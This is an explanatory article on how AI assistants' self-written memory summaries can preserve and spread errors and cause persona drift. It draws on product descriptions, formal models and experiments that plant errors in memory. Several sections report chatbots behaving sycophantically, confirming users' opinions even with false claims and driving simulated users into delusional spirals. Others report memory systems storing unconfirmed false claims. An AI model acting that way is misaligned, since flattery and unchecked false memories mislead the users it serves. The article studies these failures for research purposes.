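# Self-reinforcing errors and persona drift when AI assistants reread their own stored summaries

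## How an assistant comes to read its own summaries

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep written notes on their users and past work, and the software adds those notes to the model's input in later conversations. The model writes many of the notes itself, so a mistake in one note can shape the next conversation and be repeated in a later note. The same can happen with a flattering picture of the user or a character the assistant has taken on. Errors may therefore reinforce themselves, and the assistant's character may move lastingly away from the one its developer gave it, which is known as persona drift.

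Assistants store summaries because a language model has no memory of its own between conversations. Training sets the model's parameters, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Even within one conversation, the model can refer to an earlier message only because the software supplies that message again. Once a session (one conversation or one task run) ends, all that remains is what some program stored elsewhere. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without memory as a "stateless chat interface". The same holds for agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design for personal agents, starts from the fact that each new task begins with a fresh context, so anything meant to carry over has to be stored outside the model and supplied again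 as text.

Old chats can also affect a model more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a user's settings allow it. This changes a later model for everybody, rather than giving the present model a memory of one person.

### The memory cycle

During a session or some time afterwards, a model reads the session's text and picks out what seems worth keeping. Software stores the result, which may be a single sentence or a new version of a longer summary. When a later session opens, the software selects from the store and adds the selection to the model's input. It may search by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or by both, as in systems that Zhu and colleagues describe. A short profile can be included whole every time. The model then replies to the user's message and the stored text together. In the final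 step, called write-back, the session's output goes into memory, so the reply may become material for the next summary.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the errors that agents generate by themselves, write the memory step as an equation:

$$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes after acting, and $L_M$ stands for whatever procedure updates the memory. The agent draws on the new memory to form its working picture of its situation, and from that picture it forms its next plan and action. Each action therefore affects the next one through the memory. Only the observation brings in new information from outside, and in the survey's equations even the observation depends partly on what the agent already believes.

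Lin and colleagues use $t$ to count steps within a task, but the equation fits just as well if $t$ counts sessions and the action is a reply to a user. Because the equation is only a definition, it shows how an error could pass from one session to the next but not how often that happens.

A store can also change without a new session. In consolidation, a model rewrites stored material, which may already be a summary, into a shorter or more general form. Each rewrite can correct an old mistake, but it can also drop a qualification that an earlier version had kept.

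### Compression within one conversation

Something similar happens within a single long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation or task outgrows the window, many systems have a model replace the older part with a summary and continue from there, a step engineers call compaction. Zhu and colleagues warn that if a summary drops an early constraint or misreports how a subtask ended, all later reasoning builds on the mistake. They argue that such errors are silent, compound over time and cannot be repaired once the original text is gone. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on engineering reasoning rather than measurement.

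A compacted summary lasts only as long as the session that produced it, unless something copies it into storage. A summary stored in memory can turn up weeks later in a conversation on an unrelated subject, when the user has forgotten the remark behind it. An experiment on compaction can therefore show that models distort what they condense, but it cannot show by itself that the distortion carries over to the next session.

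### What the store contains

Five kinds of stored text appear repeatedly in products and research, and they differ a good deal in how much of the wording the model wrote.

| Kind | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Single saved fact | One statement, such as "does not own a car" | The user, by asking for it, or the model unprompted |
| User profile | A summary of who the user is, what they believe and how they like to be treated | The model, sometimes with the user's edits |
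| Lesson | A rule or strategy for reuse, such as "run the tests before changing the settings" | The model, from its past tasks |
| Identity file | The character, values and goals of the assistant | Usually a developer or user at first; the agent too, if it has permission to edit the file |
| Raw log | The unedited record of what was said and done | Software copies it; the words are the user's, the model's and those of any tools |

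Profiles and lessons involve the most interpretation. A profile may describe the user in a sentence the user never said, and a lesson is a general rule the agent drew from a handful of cases. Identity files are particularly relevant to persona drift. In SemaClaw, a file named SOUL.md maintains the agent's persona across sessions, so a change to it would affect every later session that loads it.

A raw log keeps the user's "might" and "perhaps", so it is the natural place to check a summary against. The log can still contain errors, because it also includes the model's replies, some of which may be wrong.

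### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

OpenAI launched memory for ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current system, the model added to this list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Entries tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to reference all of a user's past conversations, drawing on "insights" gathered from them as well as on facts the user had asked it to keep (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Paying subscribers had the feature first, and the rollout to free users began on 3 June 2025 (Willison, 2025). Futurism reported that some users later linked the change to mental health crises.

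The 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory used a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, in which a model reads the chat history and writes the memory from many conversations. A larger version, which continually updates a broad summary of the user, began to reach subscribers in the United States on 4 June 2026. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian news report from October, describes its extension to more countries and plans. A settings page shows an overview, which may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

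Dreaming also revises entries over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This fixes one kind of outdated entry, but a system that relied only on the date would record a cancelled trip as a completed one. OpenAI evaluates its memory system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current, but none of these criteria is a count of false entries.

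Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from a single summary towards separate entries. Anthropic's first memory feature, released in 2025, kept Claude's memories in one summary that the user could edit, with a separate memory for each project. A model updated the summary every 24 hours, and Claude used it as context in every new conversation outside a project. The feature reached all free and paid users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to a new design. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now saves topics to memory as short files during the chat, instead of summarising conversations after they end. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating whole tasks, shares the same memory when it runs in the cloud,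 and what comes up in a task carries back into chat. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations, which brings original text into the session rather than a summary. Some Enterprise customers still have the daily summary.

With the daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed its contribution to memory. Anthropic states that entries in the new files remain after the source conversation expires or the user deletes it, though users can delete entries individually.

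At first, Gemini users could save facts by hand or in conversation and ask the assistant to look at past chats, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. On 14 January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) presents as a way to connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. One person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (word fragments) Gemini can take in at once. The system therefore searches them and condenses what it finds into the model's input, a technique that *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls context packing. Gemini also builds a user profile from past chats, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Around 10 November 2026, Google began to let paying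 users in the United States read and correct a summary of what Gemini remembers, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026).

All three assistants can draw on past chats, which contain the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, so the cycle is possible. Whether errors persist through it depends on what the extraction step selects. According to the companies' descriptions, that selection depends largely on what the model judges relevant.

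### Persistence, propagation, reproduction and amplification

People who say that an assistant's memory "reinforces" errors may mean any of four things. Persistence means a stored error stays in memory. Propagation means a later session retrieves the error and it changes an answer or an action. Reproduction means this answer or action leads to a new stored entry with the same error. Amplification means the error becomes more frequent, stronger or more damaging from session to session. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next, so it matters which of the four each finding in the following sections shows.

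An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A user writes one evening that her lips tingled after a prawn curry and that she might have an allergy. The assistant's memory now reads: "User has a shellfish allergy." The "might" has gone. (Claude would by default store nothing here, because Anthropic excludes health from memory unless the user opts in.)

Three months later she has still not had a test, and the entry is still there. Inspecting the store is enough to establish this persistence. The entry may do no harm if no session retrieves it. Deleting the original chat may not remove it, since OpenAI warns that a saved memory can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted.

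Then she asks for a dinner menu for friends. The assistant leaves out shellfish and says it did so because of her allergy, so the error has propagated. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to make the same request with and without the entry, because the menu might have contained no shellfish anyway.

She doesn't correct the remark. The memory process later reviews this chat, finds "your allergy", and adds the entry "Cooks without shellfish because of her allergy." There are now two entries, and because the newer one appears to have its own source, deleting the first no longer removes the mistake. This is reproduction because the new entry derives from the old one. If she had mentioned the prawn curry again, with the same "might", and the process had dropped the word a second time, memory would look much the same, but the second entry would be an independent error.

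The error can also stop growing at this point. Later summaries may repeat it at the same strength, or drop it for lack of space. It would grow further if, for instance, consolidation merged the two entries into "severe shellfish allergy", or if the assistant moved on from menus to telling her to declare the allergy on a hospital form. The user may even become part of the loop. If she reads about "your allergy" often enough, she may begin to state it as a fact herself, and from then on the memory would record her words correctly.

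The faults that companies and reviewers have described so far cover only part of this chain. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini could tell wanting to learn a language from having mastered it, but that its summary confused real interests with experiments run on the chatbot, which is an error in the store. OpenAI's example of stale memory illustrates propagation. A user asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets suggestions for Singapore, long after the trip ended. Venkatachary lists among Gemini's known faults that it may infer from concert tickets bought for a brother that the user likes heavy metal, and that it may suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Here, too, wrong or overlooked information changes an answer. None of these cases traces the error into the next entry. Doing so would require a record of what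 the system wrote down after the wrong answer, and showing amplification would require a record over several rounds.

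## Formal models of when a stored error dies out or grows

A formal model can show which quantities determine whether a stored error fades or spreads, and therefore what an experiment has to measure, but it cannot show that errors really pass from one memory entry to the next.

### A multiplier for separate entries

Suppose an assistant's memory consists of separate entries, some of them wrong. The model that follows is an invented illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are made up. From one session to the next, a wrong entry stays in memory with probability $s$. The software retrieves it with probability $r$. If so, the assistant repeats the error in its reply with probability $a$, and the memory process then stores the repeated error as a new entry with probability $w$. On average, one wrong entry leaves behind

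$$m = s + r \cdot a \cdot w$$

wrong entries after a session, counting itself if it is still there. Here $s$ measures persistence, $r \cdot a$ propagation and $r \cdot a \cdot w$ reproduction. If $m$ is above 1, the expected number of wrong entries grows, which is one form of amplification.

With $s = 0.95$, $r = 0.3$, $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$, the multiplier is $0.95 + 0.03 = 0.98$, so the expected number of wrong entries shrinks by 2 per cent a session and halves in about 34 sessions. In the table, $r$ and $a$ stay fixed while $s$ and $w$ vary.

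| Survival $s$ | Write-back $w$ | Multiplier $m$ | Expected number of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | Halves in about 14 sessions |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.98 | Halves in about 34 sessions |
| 0.95 | 1/3 | 1 | Stays level on average |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.025 | Doubles in about 28 sessions |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays exactly as it was |

The error grows when new copies arrive faster than old ones disappear, that is, when $r \cdot a \cdot w$ exceeds $1 - s$. In the last row, the system never stores its own replies and never deletes anything, so the error doesn't multiply but remains available to every later session.

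If $m = 1.025$ and survival and copying are independent events, a single wrong entry and all its copies still die out eventually in about 65 per cent of cases. The average number of wrong entries rises because the error spreads widely in the rest. Planting one error in one assistant and watching it vanish therefore does not show that $m$ is below 1.

Write-back also matters when $m$ is below 1, because new errors keep entering the store. If one new error enters every ten sessions, a store with write-back and $m = 0.98$ settles at an average of five errors. Without write-back, $m$ is 0.95 and the average settles at two.

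The model assumes that the four probabilities are the same for every entry and every session, that entries do not affect one another, and that memory never fills up. Real systems violate all of these assumptions. Two entries with the same error may compete for one place in the assistant's input, so the second copy adds less than the first, but two entries that agree may also make the assistant more likely to repeat the error. Users sometimes correct mistakes, and consolidation can merge duplicates. Steady growth at a fixed rate at best describes the early stage. The model also counts entries but ignores their wording, so a change from "allergy" to "severe allergy" would not affect the count.

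This model suits saved facts, or the short topic files that Claude now writes, better than a single summary that the assistant rewrites in place, such as Claude's earlier daily summary. Every session outside a project loaded that whole summary, so $r$ was effectively 1, and there was usually only one statement of an error to count. Each rewrite also determines both whether the old statement stays and whether a recent chat puts it back, so $s$ and $w$ merge into one probability. If an error had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. For such a summary, the useful measurements are this survival rate, whether it rises when the assistant has repeated the error since the last rewrite, and whether the wording becomes more certain.

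### How one faulty lesson leads to another

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) breaks down the reproduction step for agents that store both raw task logs and lessons inferred from those logs. A faulty lesson enters the agent's context and may lead it to act wrongly. Software saves the log of that task, and a model later infers a new lesson from it. The new lesson may contain the same fault even if the old one is no longer in the model's context.

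The analysis needs a fixed procedure that flags some lessons as bad. It then looks at one occasion on which a model writes a new lesson, and defines three probabilities:

- Exposure, $q$, is the probability that the logs the model reads include at least one task during which the agent had a flagged lesson in its context.
- Conditional reproduction, $\alpha$, is the probability that the new lesson is itself flagged, given such exposure.
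- Admission, $\eta$, is the probability that the new lesson enters memory, given that it is flagged and that there was exposure.

The probability that all three things happen is the product $q\alpha\eta$. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the steps need not be independent. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the product would be 0.16. Maintenance could set $q$ to zero by excluding every exposed log, or keep all flagged lessons out of memory by rejecting them.

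Wang and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ is not a growth factor, meaning the number of bad lessons that one bad lesson produces. It includes bad lessons that the model would have written anyway. If half of all new lessons were flagged with or without exposure, $\alpha$ would be 0.5 even though exposure had no effect. The multiplier $m$ counts only copies that the original entry caused. To calculate $m$ from $\alpha$, a researcher would need the rate of flagged lessons without exposure, evidence that exposure causes the difference between that rate and $\alpha$, and the number of new lessons that draw on each old one.

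An audit in the same paper compares the two rates. It flags a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not, so a flagged lesson is associated with failure but not shown to be false. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more often flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as proof of reproduction. The same lessons might be retrieved for hard tasks, which also produce more failures, and the audit does not report the group sizes needed to judge the uncertainty.

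Their remark on deletion holds whatever the rates are. Deleting a parent lesson leaves its descendants in memory and does not change the logs of tasks that the agent carried out under its influence. The invented shellfish allergy would likewise persist after its first entry was deleted. A maintenance program can delete descendants too, but only if the system records which entries were in the input when it produced each log. Logs alone can also carry an error forward. This can still happen in Wang and colleagues' own design, which discards every lesson after use and beat the alternatives in most of their tests.

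### Repeated summarising and lost information

A summary can do damage without containing a false statement, if it drops something a later session needs. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, analyse this loss with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much accuracy must be given up to fit information into a limited space. If a memory of at most $B$ bits holds less than a question requires, the probability $P_e$ of a wrong answer satisfies

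$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ once the question $Q$ is known, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. Take a question with 1,024 equally likely answers, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty. If the full history settles the answer but memory has kept only 4 bits, the assistant will be wrong at least half the time, however good the model is.

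Colaco and Lahjouji use this framework to predict how errors change when an agent summarises repeatedly. If each summary overwrites the text it condenses, errors should grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries. They argue that losses accumulate and also reinforce themselves, because a mistake in one summary affects what the system retrieves for the next. If the agent keeps the original text and can look it up, errors should stay flat.

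The inequality does not establish this by itself, because it does not involve the number of summaries. If each rewrite lost a random 10 per cent of the remaining facts, 41 per cent would be gone after five rewrites and 65 per cent after ten, so the total loss would grow more slowly than linearly. For it to grow faster than linearly, each rewrite must do more damage than the last. Self-reinforcement could have that effect, but this is an additional assumption, and whether it holds is the question at issue.

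Colaco and Lahjouji tested the prediction on a small scale with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model read a long document in chunks and compacted its working memory at intervals. The document had twelve facts spread through it. One version of the model replaced its memory with a summary, while the other kept all the chunks in an archive and retrieved the relevant one when asked. The version with the archive recalled about 95 per cent of the facts however often it compacted its memory. The version with summaries recalled between 33 and 56 per cent, and did worst when it compacted most often.

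The result supports the part of the prediction that expects a flat curve, and it shows a large loss of facts from overwriting. It does not establish faster-than-linear growth, because Colaco and Lahjouji report no fit of the curve's shape and describe the loss as roughly half the facts at every frequency. The test also measured missing facts rather than false ones, and the model's answers never went back into memory. An archive also would not protect against a mistake that is already in the raw log.

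### Loops that run through the user

An error can also return because the user has come to believe it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, given her assumptions about the chatbot.

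In each round, the user states an opinion sampled from her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence and reports one. With probability $\pi$ it replies sycophantically, making whichever claim best supports her opinion, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user then updates her belief.

Each piece of evidence points to the truth only 60 per cent of the time. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on an answer by 1.5 after each reply that favours it. If she starts undecided, she becomes over 99 per cent confident in the false answer once the replies favouring it outnumber those favouring the true one by twelve. Chandra and colleagues count this level of confidence in a false answer as a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

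Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, $\pi$. With an impartial chatbot, almost no user crossed the threshold. The rate was significantly higher even at $\pi = 0.1$. At $\pi = 1$, half of all users crossed it, because they received true information only by accident and their final beliefs depended on the opinion they first voiced. As a control, they also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero, so the feedback loop does harm beyond that of false information alone.

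Two remedies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true evidence still misled some users through its selection of which evidence to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, but for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5 they still crossed the threshold more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that range, they could easily detect the sycophancy.

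This loop works without stored memory. The chatbot uses only the opinion the user has just expressed, and her belief carries the effect from one round to the next, so clearing the chatbot's memory would not undo it. A stored profile might speed up the process by letting the chatbot confirm an opinion before she voices it, but the model doesn't include one. In the model, the chatbot is also her only source of evidence, whereas most people have friends, doctors or newspapers that may contradict it.

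*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which a user forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and the chatbot generates examples that fit it rather than examples drawn from the world. The user counts these as independent evidence and becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. This, too, requires only the current conversation. A memory store could similarly mislead the assistant if two entries from one remark look like two separate observations.

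*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a user's biases and a chatbot's tendency to agree and adapt reinforce each other, so both sides change. The title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. To illustrate the idea, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a user worried that coworkers had left them out of a lunch. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six characters, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

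In the simulated conversations, more paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next message (regression coefficient 0.374), and more in a user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next one (0.450). Both estimates control for each speaker's consistency with its own earlier messages, and neither is a growth rate. Because no human took part and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia, the simulation shows that the mechanism can operate in this model, but not how often it does with real users. Dohnány and colleagues include external memory in their diagram of a personalised chatbot, but the simulated conversations did not use it.

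*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with *folie à deux* may be "more figurative than accurate", because in the classic form a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close who is not psychotic, and a chatbot cannot be psychotic. This is an objection to the diagnosis, not to the feedback, and Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays.

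*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. All three contributed to delusional conversations, but the chatbot's self-consistency did the most to sustain them. A stored summary could carry the content of those earlier replies into the next conversation, and starting a new chat would then no longer remove their influence.

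## Experiments that plant one error and follow it

To measure how an error persists and spreads, an experimenter can run the same conversation with and without one planted error and compare the later replies and memory. If the runs are otherwise the same, any difference beyond chance is due to the error.

### Four versions of one conversation

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the design to separate two ways a wrong reply can affect later ones. The reply may enter memory, where the model reads it again. The user may also believe it and base the next question on it.

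The researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns, a turn being one question and one reply. A language model played the user, and each conversation had one target fact, such as a preference, a plan or a routine. At turn 3, the researchers replaced the assistant's reply with a prepared one, which had a correct and a wrong version that differed only in the target fact. The program that updates the memory and the simulated user could each receive either version, so every conversation had four runs, in which the error entered through memory only, through the user's next question only, through both, or not at all. Each run then continued without intervention for 12 turns, with its own questions, replies and memory updates.

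Two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, played the assistant. In the main experiment, a model rewrote the assistant's running memory after every turn. Xiao and colleagues assume that each reply depends only on the current question and the current memory, so a turn in their experiment works much like a very short session.

They measured the error's influence in four ways. The table gives the effect one turn after the error, calculated as the average for runs with the error on both routes minus the average for runs without it.

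| Measure | What it records | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | Whether the reply to the user's own next question contains the error | 0.584 | 0.642 |
| Memory | Whether the memory contains the error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Direct question | Whether the model gives the wrong answer to a question about the target fact | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Preference | How far the model's probabilities favour the wrong answer, in bits per token | 2.726 | 1.646 |

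The value 0.584 means that the share of replies with the error was 58 percentage points higher than in the runs without the planted error. For the first three measures, a larger model judged whether a text stated the error, assumed it or relied on it. Quoting or correcting the error did not count. A second judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with 91.9 per cent of the verdicts. It found fewer errors overall, but every total effect kept the same direction.

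The preference measure can detect a tendency that does not show in the model's words. It compares a prepared wrong answer $a_e$ with a prepared right answer $a_c$ to the direct question:

$$\frac{\log_2 P(a_e)}{|a_e|} - \frac{\log_2 P(a_c)}{|a_c|}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, given the question and the memory, and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. A shift of 2.726 bits makes the wrong answer's tokens, on average, about 6.6 times more likely relative to the right answer's tokens.

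The value of 1.0 for memory results from how the researchers selected their cases. They kept a conversation only if the erroneous reply had put the error into memory and the correct reply had left memory clean. This gave them 125 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The experiment therefore shows what happens once an error has been written to memory, but not how often an error in a reply is written there.

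### How the error faded

Twelve turns after the planted error, its effect on ordinary replies had fallen from 0.584 to 0.040 for Qwen and from 0.642 to 0.067 for OLMo, an average loss of about a fifth of the remaining effect per turn. The error's traces in memory and in answers to direct questions also declined, but they lasted longer.

The gap between the measures matters if you judge a memory by the assistant's replies. An ordinary reply may be free of the error only because the user has changed the subject. When the researchers asked directly about the target fact, they could still bring out errors that had disappeared from ordinary conversation.

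How long an error lasted also depended on what it was about. Wrong preferences lasted longest with Qwen, while wrong plans lasted longest with OLMo. Errors about constraints, decisions and profile facts generally faded sooner or disappeared and reappeared. These differences are less certain than the overall decline because there were at most 24 conversations for each kind of error.

The memory route had a stronger effect than the question route on the memory itself, on direct questions and on the preference measure. The two routes did not multiply each other. To test this, Xiao and colleagues calculated an interaction effect:

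$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{memory}} - E_{\text{question}}$$

Each $E$ is the difference between one kind of run and the run without the error. A positive $I$ would mean that the two routes have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The values of $I$ were mostly negative or close to zero. The researchers suggest that the routes overlap, since a reply that already contains the error cannot contain it a second time. For the memory measure, this ceiling alone rules out a positive $I$ at first, because the memory route already puts the error into every store. The effect on ordinary replies never came near its ceiling, so the lack of a clear positive interaction is more informative there.

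One comparison in this experiment comes close to testing whether the error makes new copies of itself in memory. In the runs where the error entered only through the user's question, memory was still clean at the next turn, so any error that appeared there later must have come from the continuing conversation. Planting the error in the question had a small effect on memory compared with planting it in memory directly. New copies were therefore much rarer than cases where the old error survived. The runs that planted the error in memory can't separate the two, because when a model rewrites its memory, it may be keeping the old error or writing it back from the conversation.

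### A rewritten summary and separate entries

In the running memory, the error became steadily less common as the model rewrote the text. Xiao and colleagues also tested a memory that stored every exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three entries whose wording best matched the current question. The error remained in that memory at a high rate until the end.

This fits the illustrative multiplier in the previous section, because an error can drop out at each rewrite but always survives ($s = 1$) in a store that only adds entries. Claude's current topic files are closer to separate entries, and ChatGPT's continually updated summary is closer to the running memory, but both products are more complicated than the systems in the experiment.

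The faster decay of errors in summaries may not be an advantage, because a rewrite can drop true facts just as easily, as happened in Colaco and Lahjouji's test. The comparison of the two designs also measured only whether the error remained in memory, not how many more wrong replies the separate entries would have caused.

### Repairing the memory or the conversation

In another experiment with Qwen and the running memory, Xiao and colleagues repaired some of the runs shortly before the third turn after the error by restoring the conversation, the memory or both to a state without the error. They then kept asking the direct question.

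| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to almost exactly the joint one, which fits the finding that the routes do not multiply each other's effects. If a user deletes a false memory entry in the middle of a chat, the mistake may remain in the earlier messages and can still influence later ones. In this experiment, repairing memory alone left about 30 per cent of the effect.

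The researchers had planted the error, so they knew what it was and could replace it with an error-free memory, but a user or a maintenance program has to find the error first.

### Altered records that pass as evidence

A false record can be hard to find because it looks like any other. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handles both text and images. They took conversations from the Mem-Gallery benchmark, chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly, and altered the records those answers depended on. A distortion replaced the needed fact with a plausible wrong value. An omission removed the fact. In one record, for example, a 20–40 per cent saving in delivery time became "a significant amount". The system carried the altered records through all later updates to the end of the conversation, then answered the questions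 again.

Some answers would turn wrong even after a harmless edit, because any change to a record alters the input of every later step and a model's output also varies by chance. To allow for this, Jiang and colleagues repeated each run with a control edit that reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

After 133 distortions, the assistant answered 45 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 2 per cent after the control edits, a rise of 43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 53). After 130 omissions, the rise was 25 points. At the end of the conversation, 80 per cent of the distortions and 65 per cent of the omissions were still in memory. In the other cases, a later update had restored the correct fact. For each of the 267 wrong answers across all the record edits, the researchers restored only the missing or altered fact and asked the question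 again. The assistant then answered 209 correctly, so most of the failures came from the planted error.

When a distortion led to a wrong answer, the assistant cited the altered record as its evidence in 97 per cent of cases. A reader who checked the answer against that record would have found that the two agreed.

Much depended on what else was in memory. Jiang and colleagues separated the cases in which other records or stored images still supported the right answer from those in which nothing else did:

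| Planted error | Other evidence in memory | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control edit | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | 71% | 3% | 68 |
| Distortion | Yes | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| Omission | No | 61% | 2% | 59 |
| Omission | Yes | 9% | 4% | 5 |

Correct information elsewhere in memory thus prevents most of the damage. This protection could weaken if an error is copied into other records, because those records may then support it. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers planted one error at a time. They expect errors repeated across several records to be the hardest to find, since every check against memory would confirm them.

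Jiang and colleagues asked the model that had built the memory to trace its own answers back to the stored records. Without any hint that an answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a single distortion. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong and allowed up to five attempts, it identified the stage at which the distortion had entered in 57 per cent of cases. Across the full benchmark, where a smaller version of the model checked every answer without hints, self-repair raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 per cent. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong.

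The conversations in these tests were fixed in advance, and the assistant's new answers never went back into memory. The results are therefore strong evidence that errors persist and propagate, but the tests could not show whether an error in memory leads to answers that add new errors once they are stored.

### Where memory errors begin

Planted errors show what a mistake does once it is there, and a different method can show where mistakes come from. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, recorded every operation of four memory systems as they processed test conversations. For 160 questions that the systems answered wrongly, annotators then looked for the earliest operation responsible. They sorted the failures into five types:

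- **Extraction error:** the needed information never enters memory.
- **Update error:** a later change to an entry removes or degrades the information.
- **Deletion error:** the system removes an entry that contains the information.
- **Retrieval error:** the information is in memory, but the search does not bring it into the model's input.
- **Response error:** the model has all the information it needs and still answers wrongly.

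The mix of errors depended on the system. One system stored the raw messages without extracting facts from them, so it had no extraction errors. Mem0, which uses a model to extract and update facts, had the most varied errors. It tended to keep general information about the user and lose the details, and some updates gave an unchanged entry a new date. All four systems made response errors. The annotators found no deletion errors, but Mem0 was the only system that could delete entries, and deletions made up about 1 per cent of its changes to memory.

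While collecting these cases, the annotators also found 67 apparent failures in which the test's reference answer was wrong or unsupported. These made up more than a quarter of all the cases, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between scores on such tests.

The five types describe how true information gets lost or goes unused. They fit an added falsehood less well, because Deng and colleagues start from a question that the system failed to answer. Their method misses the false shellfish allergy if no test question concerns shellfish.

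### How often systems store false entries unprompted

Counting added falsehoods requires comparing everything in the store with the conversation. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this for several commercial and open-source memory systems in *HaluMem*. They generated conversations for 20 invented users, about 1,500 turns per user, and listed nearly 15,000 items that a good memory should contain. After each session that included such items, GPT-4o checked the system's stored memories against both the list and the conversation.

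In some sessions, the assistant mentions a false memory that the user never confirms. In one example, it recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and speaks of Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. Chen and colleagues included 2,648 such false claims and counted how many each system ignored. The last column of the table gives the share that each system stored rather than ignored.

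| System | Listed items it stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Unconfirmed false claims it stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43% | 62% | 44% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% |

All of the systems scored below 62 per cent accuracy. Partly correct entries received half credit, so the shortfall does not show how many entries were pure invention. Entries that matched something on the list were 86 to 92 per cent accurate, and the systems lost most of their points on extra entries that nobody had asked for. Accuracy fell to between 26 and 46 per cent when the researchers added unrelated exchanges to bring each user's history to about a million tokens.

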